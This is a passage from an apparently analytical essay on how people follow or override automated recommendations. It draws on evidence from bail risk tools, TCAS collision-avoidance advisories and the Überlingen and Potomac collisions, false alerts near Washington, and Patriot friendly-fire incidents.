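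The effect may also have faded. Esthappan (2024) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that a 2018 evaluation by Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as officials' support for it waned, fell just as sharply. Albright's 15 points is an average over two years, so the effect may have been larger at first and smaller later.

### A similar change in immigration detention

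Officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also use a risk-assessment tool when deciding whether to detain people in immigration proceedings. Until 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

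After the tool stopped recommending release for anyone, the rate at which officers followed its detention recommendations fell only slightly. When officers ordered a release against its recommendation, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so it's unclear which change reduced releases. ICE officers also answer to supervisors, whereas Kentucky's judges make their own decisions. For an officer who expects her supervisor to reverse a release, a recommendation to detain is close to an order. The ICE figures are better evidence that an agency can change its policy by changing its software than that officers trusted the software.

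### Blame, obedience and trust

The rise in Kentucky fits Albright's explanation that recommendations protect judges from blame, but the court records don't measure blame. Judges may also have complied because the recommendation was in a statute and they thought it was their job to respect the legislature's wishes. Or the law may have changed their idea of how risky "moderate" was. In her abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright makes a broader claim than in the 2025 paper, attributing the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". That could include blame, the discomfort of going against a recommendation, or the trouble of justifying an override.

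Defendants with a score of 0 are a slight puzzle for the blame explanation. Suppose such a defendant has a 5% risk of offending or missing court. Under the simple version of the blame rule described earlier, a judge would demand money from him only if she minded a visible mistake more than 20 times as much as detaining him. Some judges may be that cautious, but demanding money may also have been a habit that the law interrupted.

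Judges can follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which used cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Mistakenly high or low recommendations still affected the sentences judges gave. A judge has no good reason to give a longer sentence because of an arithmetic error, so these cases are fairly direct evidence of over-reliance.

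Elections can also test the blame explanation, because they change how much a judge has to lose. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rates at which defendants offended or missed court changed little. Judges seem unlikely to have trusted the program more just because an election was near. They may have wanted to be able to blame the program if a decision turned out badly, or to look tough, which would also lead them to follow more recommendations to detain.

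Trust doesn't explain the change in Kentucky very well either. The checklist was the same in July 2011 as in May, so judges had no new evidence that it was accurate, but they acted on it much more often. The legislature's endorsement might have raised their opinion of it, and the records can't rule that out because nobody asked the judges what they thought.

### How judges describe using scores

From July 2022 to July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about how they used risk scores in bail hearings, and he watched hearings in one of the courts. His study did not include Kentucky's 2011 courts.

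Many of the judges doubted the scores but used them anyway, especially when short of time. One said if he ran into court without preparing, he would open the file and go straight to the score. Another knew the scores could rest on inaccurate interviews or incomplete criminal records, but still found very high or very low ones useful. These accounts fit the effort explanation, since the judges relied on the scores most when they had little time to check them.

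The judges also overrode scores that seemed wrong to them. One dismissed a high score because it reflected the long criminal history of a 62-year-old charged with having 0.1 grams of crack cocaine. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, the same judge detained a man with a low score because his case involved a high-capacity gun magazine. The tool didn't account for weapons, so she was adding information it lacked, though nobody can check whether she improved on the score.

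Several judges feared that a defendant they had released would appear in the news. One admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges cited the scores when the scores supported an unpopular decision, and otherwise said that they were ruling "despite" them. This is the most direct evidence for the blame explanation, because the judges described the motive themselves. It also shows that a score can shield judges from some blame even without a recommendation.

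How often judges act on these motives can't be determined from interviews, and people don't always know why they made a decision. The 27 judges interviewed were also fewer than half of the 61 who handled bail hearings in those courts. But their accounts fit a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites. In it, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tools' recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges reported usually deciding in line with the recommendations without usually agreeing with the scores.

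An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with Pennsylvania judges who ignored a sentencing tool's recommendations, most often because they found it unhelpful. Critics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to stop showing judges the risk scores and the detailed figures behind them. Removing that information may have prevented some misuse, but it also gave judges less reason to follow the recommendations.

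### Whether judges should override less often

When judges override a program's recommendation, they might be correcting its mistakes or adding their own. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this in a large mid-Atlantic city where a program recommends whether bail judges should release or detain each defendant.

A judge who releases more people than the program recommends will usually see more crimes and missed court dates, but that may only mean she is more willing to accept them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the program would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants.

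For example, suppose the judge and the program would each release 80 of 100 people, but the judge detains ten whom the program would release and releases ten whom it would detain. Suppose also that one of the ten she detains would have offended or missed court if released, and that four of the ten she releases do. Her overrides then cause three more people to offend or miss court. Her preference for leniency can't explain this, because she and the program release the same number of people.

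Nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. But the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges deal with similar people. Angelova and colleagues measured how the failure rate changed from strict judges to lenient ones, and extended that trend to estimate what the rate would have been if judges had released everyone in a given range of risk scores. They got similar results with other ways of extending the trend and with other definitions of failure.

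On average, judges' overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the program about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants. They seem to have made better use of information that the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also had a stronger tendency, mentioned earlier, to become harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

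These results suggest that under-reliance is a bigger problem than over-reliance in that city, at least for predicting who will offend or miss court. A rule against overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Judges would also struggle to tell which group they are in, because they see only some of their mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues deliberately held the number of people released fixed, so the comparison can't be used to determine how many people a court should release. In Kentucky, that was the number legislators most wanted to change.

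## Flight records and pilot surveys on collision-avoidance instructions

Airline pilots have less freedom than bail judges to decline a directive. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, pilots are supposed to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. European radar records suggest that they often respond too weakly or not at all, and pilots gave some of the reasons in a survey.

The best-known figures come from press accounts of a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. FlightGlobal reported that pilots had flown only 38% of 1,184 advisories correctly after eight seconds, had not followed nearly 24%, and had done the opposite of what TCAS instructed in 33%. EUROCONTROL later removed duplicates, which left 1,176 advisories and hardly changed the percentages. It also added a second scoring method, under which the share of opposite responses was 1% instead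 of 34%.

### Two ways of scoring a response

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to ground radar stations. The researchers left out advisories shorter than eight seconds, because pilots have five seconds to start responding and the aircraft then needs time to change its vertical speed.

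Their first method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed that the advisory required. A climb advisory requires 1,500 feet per minute. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) gives the ranges for this case: a climb of 1,200 to 2,200 feet per minute is correct, a faster climb is excessive, a slower one is too weak, and any descent is opposite.

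Method B also accounts for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory began. The pilot has five seconds to react, and vertical speed should then change by about 483 feet per minute every second (a quarter of gravitational acceleration) until it reaches the required speed. A margin of 300 feet per minute allows for errors in the data. A response is classed as weak if the change is in the right direction but too small, absent if the change is no more than the margin, and opposite if the change is in the wrong direction.

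Suppose a pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when she hears "Climb, climb", and she responds exactly as the standard describes. After eight seconds, she has been slowing her descent for three seconds but is still going down at about 550 feet per minute. Method A scores this as an opposite response, while Method B scores it as correct. After 12 seconds, she is climbing at about 1,380 feet per minute, which both methods score as correct.

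| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Absent | not separated | not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Both methods can also count a pilot as complying when she changed nothing. A pilot who is already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to climb complies by continuing at that rate. About half of the aircraft that received an instruction to climb were already climbing.

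### Results by type of instruction

About 65% of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS often issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond it. This table shows how often pilots responded correctly to each type of instruction:

| Instruction | Number | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
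|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% | 63% | 62% |

The 12-second figures cover only advisories that lasted that long, and Method B's figure for levelling off leaves out about a tenth of those.

Methods A and B disagree about opposite responses mostly when the instruction is to level off. At eight seconds, Method A counts 315 responses to these instructions as opposite, and Method B counts one. In most of the 315, the pilot was slow to level off but had not sped up in the wrong direction.

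The poor results for climbing and descending are harder to explain away, because the two methods agree about them at 12 seconds. Method B's figures are also evidence against the possibility that prompt responses end conflicts early, leaving only the badly flown advisories to last 12 seconds. Pilots had responded correctly at eight seconds in 24% of the climb and descend advisories that ended before 12 seconds, compared with 35% of those that continued.

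Many of these pilots did not respond at all. Under Method B, 63 of the 270 instructions to climb or descend had no response at eight seconds. Four seconds later, 41 of those 63 were still active, and pilots still had not responded to 36 of them. Pilots did worst when they had been flying level. They responded correctly to only two of 38 instructions to leave level flight, compared with 25 of 81 to reverse a climb or descent.

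These failures may have made some encounters more dangerous. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at aircraft that passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally of each other. When pilots followed an instruction to climb or descend, the aircraft passed about 460 feet apart vertically on average, compared with 280 feet when pilots did not respond. But only seven of these cases involved a correct response, and the distance also depended on factors such as what the other aircraft did. Instructions to level off showed no such pattern, probably because many of the aircraft would have levelled off 1,000 feet apart anyway.

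### What radar can't show

Radar data is fairly coarse for judging a response that lasts a few seconds. The system updates every four seconds, and advisories reach it without an exact time. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) note in *What's Going On Up There?* that the eight-second mark could fall up to 11 seconds after the advisory began, which would give pilots three extra seconds to respond. However, the tracking software also estimates and smooths vertical speeds, which can make a prompt response look late.

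The data also doesn't show what was happening in the cockpit. A pilot who ignored an instruction to descend might have been responding to a more urgent warning about the ground. Flight recorder data would be more precise, but airlines seldom share their analyses of it. The researchers did not study why pilots failed to comply. They also left out 144 advisories of another type because the radar messages lacked the vertical speed limits.

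### What pilots reported

EUROCONTROL and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, had already surveyed pilots anonymously online about their experience. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports that 3,800 pilots from 95 countries responded, of whom 1,387 had received at least one advisory in the previous five years.

Of the 1,321 pilots who continued with the survey, 194 (14.7%) had been in at least one situation where they could not follow an advisory or did not follow it precisely. Many had received more than one advisory, so EUROCONTROL estimates that about 11% of the advisories were not followed. A EUROCONTROL poster, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, summarises the main result as 15% of advisories not followed, but 15% is the share of pilots. The poster also mentions 6% opposite responses without explaining what that is a percentage of.

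The survey recorded 131 reasons for not following an advisory:

| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| Saw or visually avoided the other aircraft | 59 |
| Advisory ended before a response was possible | 20 |
| Too close to the ground | 14 |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 |
| Contradictory instructions from air traffic control | 5 |
| Heard the other pilot responding on the radio | 4 |
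| Training did not cover this type of advisory | 2 |
| Misread the display | 0 |
| Other | 15 |

EUROCONTROL considers that about 38% of these cases might have had a legitimate reason, such as being too close to the ground. Seeing the other aircraft doesn't count as a legitimate reason, but it made up 59 of the 81 remaining answers.

### Why the survey and the radar disagree

The survey suggests that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories, while the radar study suggests 45% or 62% at eight seconds, depending on the method. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions of compliance. A pilot who was told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and managed 900 may think she complied. If weak and excessive responses count as compliance, Method B's rate of non-compliance falls to 10%, close to the survey's estimate. That match could be a coincidence, since the survey also included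 advisories that were too short for the radar study.

Pilots also can't report mistakes they never noticed, and they may forget or leave out ones that embarrass them. Before the survey, EUROCONTROL had found even lower rates, 4% worldwide and 1% in Europe, in two IATA studies that searched databases for keywords. A case usually appears in a database only if someone thought it was worth reporting.

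The radar study and the survey also differed in their mix of advisories. In the radar study, which covered one busy region, most were instructions to level off. In the survey, about half of the advisories pilots described following were instructions to climb or descend. Pilots may remember these more dramatic manoeuvres better, or the mix may differ in other parts of the world.

### Possible causes

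A weak response looks the same on radar whether the pilot was startled, out of practice or doubtful about the instruction. Pilots' survey answers can distinguish one deliberate choice from another, but they are poor evidence about errors such as misreading a display.

The most common deliberate choice was to rely on looking out of the window. Pilots who trust TCAS can still do this if they believe they have better information this time. This is dangerous because the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and because another aircraft's path is hard to judge by eye in a few seconds.

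The altitude data partly support the pilots' explanation. In the survey, 46% of unfollowed advisories occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of followed ones. Other aircraft are usually easier to see at low altitude because they approach more slowly. But in the radar study, as measured by Method A, pilots responded correctly at eight seconds to 20% of instructions to climb or descend above about 18,000 feet, and to 28% of those below. Looking out of the window is unlikely to explain most of the failures at high altitude.

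Only six answers cited distrust, and EUROCONTROL seems to have counted those among the possibly legitimate ones. Some pilots may have doubted a particular instruction without distrusting TCAS in general. Suppose a pilot is about to level off at her assigned altitude when she gets a TCAS instruction to level off immediately. She knows she was going to stop 1,000 feet short of the other aircraft anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots in this position wait to level off until they reach their assigned altitude. If she gets there within 12 seconds, the radar can record compliance even though the instruction did not change what she did.

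Contradictory instructions from controllers account for only five of the 131 answers. They are a serious hazard, but they do not seem to explain most non-compliance.

The evidence on misreading is mixed. No pilot in the survey gave misreading as a reason for not following an instruction, but pilots who misread one might think they had followed it. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which didn't specify whether to increase or reduce it. EUROCONTROL describes many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) says the next version, which replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", was designed partly to prevent these "wrong way" responses. Under Method B, there was only one opposite response to 759 of the new instructions, which suggests that pilots now seldom mistake the direction.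 But nobody has scored the old instruction by the same method, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The survey gave little sign that surprise was a major cause of poor responses. A traffic advisory should reduce surprise by warning pilots before the instruction, but pilots had received one in 80% of the cases where they followed the instruction and 76% of the cases where they did not. Surprise should also delay responses more often than prevent them. That fits some of the slow responses to instructions to level off, but not the 36 instructions to climb or descend that still had no response after 12 seconds.

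Pilots get very little practice with real advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski found about one for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every eight years. Simulator training therefore matters, but it is uneven. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on an aviation safety website, pilots practised the less common advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Pilots whose instructors did not warn them that an advisory was coming tended to respond better in real flights.

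Of the pilots who had not followed an advisory, only about 5% reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of training can't be the main cause, though poor or unrealistic training might be. In the radar data, airline crews failed to respond to 15% of instructions to climb or descend, compared with 38% for business aircraft. Better training of airline crews may explain the difference, but business aircraft may also fly more often where pilots rely on sight, and the comparison includes only 56 instructions to business aircraft.

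### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

One response is to give the pilot less to do by letting the autopilot fly the advisory on aircraft equipped for it. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director can display steering guidance for following the advisory. EUROCONTROL's 2017 report identifies this as the only measure available to the crew that could limit the harm when pilots do not follow an advisory correctly.

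The equipment should help most with weak responses, which made up 104 of the 270 responses to climb and descend instructions at eight seconds under Method B. It should help less with pilots who can see the other aircraft and have decided not to comply, since they may override the autopilot for the same reason.

Airbus also describes a function that reduces the number of advisories. After a traffic advisory, the autopilot slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, so TCAS is less likely to predict a collision. This should prevent many of the level-off instructions that pilots now consider unnecessary. It may also make the remaining advisories more credible, though that is a guess.

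There is little published evidence on how much these functions improve compliance. The radar study did not record which aircraft had them. By Method B, crews of the Airbus A320 family responded correctly to 29% of instructions to climb or descend, compared with 36% for crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900. This comparison provides almost no evidence about the autopilot function, because the numbers are small and many of the Airbuses may not have had it.

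Flight-recorder data could provide better evidence, especially if it showed whether the autopilot was flying the manoeuvre. IATA recommends that airlines use Method B to monitor their own crews, and it planned to add measures based on that method to its shared flight-data dashboard in 2025. IATA's announcement gives no compliance rates, so we can't tell from it whether pilots' responses improved in 2025 or 2026.

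## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators can often find out what pilots saw, said or believed, which radar doesn't show, because they have cockpit voice recordings, data from onboard computers, and interviews with the people involved. Four cases show different ways a directive can fail. In the first, two directives conflicted. In the second, a system withheld an instruction seconds before a collision. In the third, pilots received instructions to avoid aircraft that weren't there, and in the fourth, a weapon system classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

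### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had been cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and TCAS was working in both.

The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs what happened on the ground and in both cockpits. A controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations, and because the phone line he needed wasn't working, he had spent much of the previous few minutes on a delayed flight. Maintenance had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, and he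 didn't know it was off. He contacted the Tupolev 43 seconds before the collision.

| Time | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Descend, descend" | TCAS: "Climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 21:34:58 | The captain switches off the autopilot and starts down | |
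| 21:34:59 | | A third pilot points out that TCAS is telling them to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:02 | | The pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:05 | | The pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a TCAS descent by radio | |
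| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "Increase climb". The third pilot speaks up again |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both descended. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have worked if TCAS hadn't reacted, since the Boeing would presumably have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The two TCAS instructions would normally have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them.

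TCAS didn't take the controller's instruction into account, and the controller couldn't see that TCAS had issued instructions of its own. By then he thought he had solved the problem, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report, which partly overlapped with a call from the delayed flight on another frequency.

The Tupolev's captain needed to predict what the Boeing would do, and knowing how reliable controllers generally were did little to help him. If there was an 80% chance that the Boeing's crew would obey an instruction to descend, then descending himself meant an 80% chance that both aircraft would descend together.

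The pilot who followed the controller instead of TCAS, the collision avoidance system, may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction. BFU, the German accident investigator, suggests this as one possible reason for his choice, along with high expectations of controllers and reservations about TCAS, but couldn't establish which was right. The controller had also spoken first and urgently, and BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't. The crew's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS resolution advisory. The pilots had taken a TCAS course without any simulator practice.

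The BFU judged that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly. Complying with a coordinated directive can therefore still fail if the other crew doesn't comply. As a partial safeguard, TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft that was originally higher had already dropped more than 100 feet below the other. The two aircraft descended together and never met those conditions. TCAS's designers had made reversals hard to trigger because frequent changes of direction would have made pilots trust it less.

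The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the staffing in Zurich and the incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS. It recommended clearer rules and technology to send resolution advisories to controllers automatically. Such technology would have given the Zurich controller some of the information he lacked.

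The danger of conflicting instructions was already known. Law was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the collision happened. The bulletin describes an incident in which a controller told a crew to do the opposite of the TCAS instruction.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed, but it gave the crew a warning without instructions on what to do.

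*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the collision of a helicopter and a jet. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, which was then 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. The instructor on the helicopter said he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The board concluded that he hadn't positively identified it. Because of poor radio reception, the crew also hadn't heard the word "circling", from which they would have known that the jet was heading for a different runway from the others.

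Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet. At about the same time, the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" at 448 feet, with the helicopter about one nautical mile away. Three seconds later, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots had pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The instructor in the helicopter again said he had the aircraft in sight. The jet's crew pulled up sharply about one second before impact.

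The jet was already below about 900 feet, the height at which TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories to a descending aircraft, so its crew received only a traffic advisory, which reported that another aircraft was close but didn't direct them to manoeuvre. According to slides from NTSB (2026), the airline had taught them that after a traffic advisory they should look for the other aircraft, but mustn't manoeuvre on the advisory alone. After a resolution advisory, they must manoeuvre at once, even against a controller's instructions. Without a resolution advisory, the crew therefore didn't have permission to manoeuvre before seeing the helicopter.

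The helicopter was hard to find. The spoken warning gave no direction, so a pilot had to look down at the display before knowing where to look outside. The helicopter was dim, hardly moved across the pilots' view and had city lights behind it. The crew were also busy with a demanding turn at night. They didn't mention the warning aloud, so it's unclear from the recording whether they looked for the helicopter. At its rate of descent, the jet was about six seconds from 400 feet when the warning sounded, and below that height TCAS suppresses even spoken warnings during a descent.

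The assumption that failed was about how to balance needless instructions against collisions that instructions could have prevented. Every altitude limit involves this trade-off. Designers set this limit when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. According to the NTSB, newer transponders can indicate whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limit. The trade-off may have been sensible at first and become outdated as the technology improved.

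NTSB tested this with simulations of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. The new system would have warned the jet's crew about eight seconds earlier, but its current altitude limits would also have prevented a resolution advisory. When the investigators allowed advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. That reduction depends on pilots flying the manoeuvre, and the European radar data suggest that many would fly it badly or not at all. Lower limits could also produce more needless instructions during landings. But other safety studies cited by NTSB found that ACAS X reduces alerts by 65% overall, so some could be added and the total would still be lower than it is with TCAS.

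The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and study whether it can safely lower the limits. It also asked for displays that show which way other aircraft are heading, and for warnings that pilots can hear. The helicopter had no built-in collision-warning system. Its pilots carried tablets that could have shown the jet and sounded an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but the pilots probably weren't looking at them, and they couldn't have heard an alert over the noise.

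The NTSB blamed the collision mainly on the FAA rather than on the missing instruction. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a landing path, failed to act on evidence of the danger and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB also named other causes, including the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet and the workload in the control tower, and listed the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor.

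### False advisories near the same airport

About a month later, crews landing at the same airport received TCAS warnings about aircraft that didn't exist. One crew, at about 1,200 feet, told controllers that something was "diving straight onto us", according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. The FAA said there had been no conflicting traffic.

A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), based on an FAA briefing, gives the fullest official account of the cause. During the first week of March, aircraft near the airport received ten false resolution advisories, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters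 to prevent interference, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those terms and without notifying the agency.

Officials disagreed about who was responsible. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing the equipment, and that the Navy had used the same band as TCAS despite an earlier warning from the FAA. FlightGlobal reported that the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The evidence for radio interference is fairly strong because it comes from the FAA's measurements. It is less clear how the interference came to look like an approaching aircraft, and which equipment the Secret Service had used was still an open question in the letter.

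The inputs were wrong, and the pilots had no good way to tell. They couldn't have known about the equipment, because nobody had told even the FAA it was in use. A controller might have seen nothing on radar, but pilots are supposed to respond to an alert before asking a controller about it. They could look outside, but not seeing an aircraft was weak evidence that none was there, since the jet's crew in January didn't see the helicopter until about a second before the collision.

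Complying was reasonable even though most advisories near the airport that week may have been false. The NTSB found that aircraft within 10 nautical miles normally received about 15 resolution advisories a month, or 3.5 a week. With ten false ones added, about 74% of that week's advisories would have been false. If only one genuine advisory in 100 prevents a collision, an advisory that week would have had about a 0.26% chance of preventing one. Following it would still be right if a collision is more than about 385 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, which seems a safe assumption, although breaking off a landing in crowded airspace has its own risks.

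The false alerts may have harmed pilots' later trust more than they harmed the aircraft that received them. A pilot who has climbed in response to a false alert might hesitate at the next one, especially if nobody explains what went wrong. Nobody has published a measurement of whether that happened in Washington.

### Friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles

Misclassification by a weapon system can kill people, whereas a false instruction to climb usually does little harm. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which fired on the Patriot's radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the task force that reviewed Patriot's performance still considered it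 a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches two out of 11. *60 Minutes* counted three out of 12, or 25%, apparently because it included the aircraft that Patriot tracked but didn't shoot at.

Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described screens that sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles where there was nothing, or where there was a friendly aircraft. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), he recalled operators wondering whether a target was real. But an operator who suspects an error has very little time to check, because waiting could be fatal if the missile is real.

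The inference assumption failed first, because the system misidentified what it had detected. The context assumption also failed. According to a summary of its review, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised how the military identified friendly aircraft and its inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, in a briefing, the Army also called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

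Even a small error rate could be dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead were friendly, for the same reason that most alarms for a rare condition are false. If a battery observes 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, and it recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, half of its 20 missile alerts will be for friendly aircraft.

The task force also found that Patriot largely ran automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't examine each target, but it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

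It is less clear that the operators themselves trusted Patriot too much. The review criticised the Army's training and how it divided work between people and machine, and Riggs's account suggests that some operators had doubts. An operator can doubt a classification and still let the system fire because he has no better information.

Giving operators a larger role helps only if they have the skills for it. According to its briefing, the Army had trained operators for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and they had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft. Afterwards, Hawley led the Army's work on making operators more vigilant (Hawley, 2017). A decade after the incidents, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

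The identification problem wasn't new either. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise" and says the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### Mechanisms and rates

One well-investigated accident can prove that a kind of failure is possible. The Überlingen collision showed that two sources of good instructions are not always safer than one. Investigators can also find causes that no experimenter would think to include, such as a phone line under repair. But accidents can't show how often a failure happens, or how often following a directive prevents one.

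Suppose pilots receive 10,000 resolution advisories, follow 9,000 and ignore 1,000, and one collision happens in each group. The collision rate would be one in 9,000 when pilots complied and one in 1,000 when they didn't. Investigators can't see that ninefold difference from the accidents alone, because flights that follow an advisory and land safely don't get long reports. They would study one collision with a compliant crew and one without, and it might look as though complying made no difference.

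The 18% figure for Patriot has a similar limit. It is the share of the system's targets that were friendly, not the chance that it would shoot at a friendly aircraft flying past. Calculating that chance would require a count of the friendly aircraft that Patriot did not shoot at.

Incident reports include more near misses, but still only a fraction of them. In one voluntary reporting scheme, the NTSB found about 18 pilot reports a year of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near Washington National. Automatic records show that helicopters and aeroplanes there came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters were probably routine, with pilots who could see each other, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The FAA had both kinds of record before the collision but didn't recognise the danger in either.

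Some safety bulletins also describe successes. In two of the seven events in Law's bulletin, crews followed their advisories accurately and were much safer for it, while in the other five the responses were inadequate. Law used these events to argue for better training, so the proportion doesn't measure how often pilots respond badly. To estimate that rate, researchers need records that include uneventful cases, such as the European radar data.

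## Rules on when people may or must follow a system

At the time of the Überlingen collision, the international rules on TCAS were partly contradictory. They now clearly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory. US law on medical software, by contrast, regulates a program most lightly when a clinician can reject its advice after examining the reasons for it.

### The duty to follow a resolution advisory

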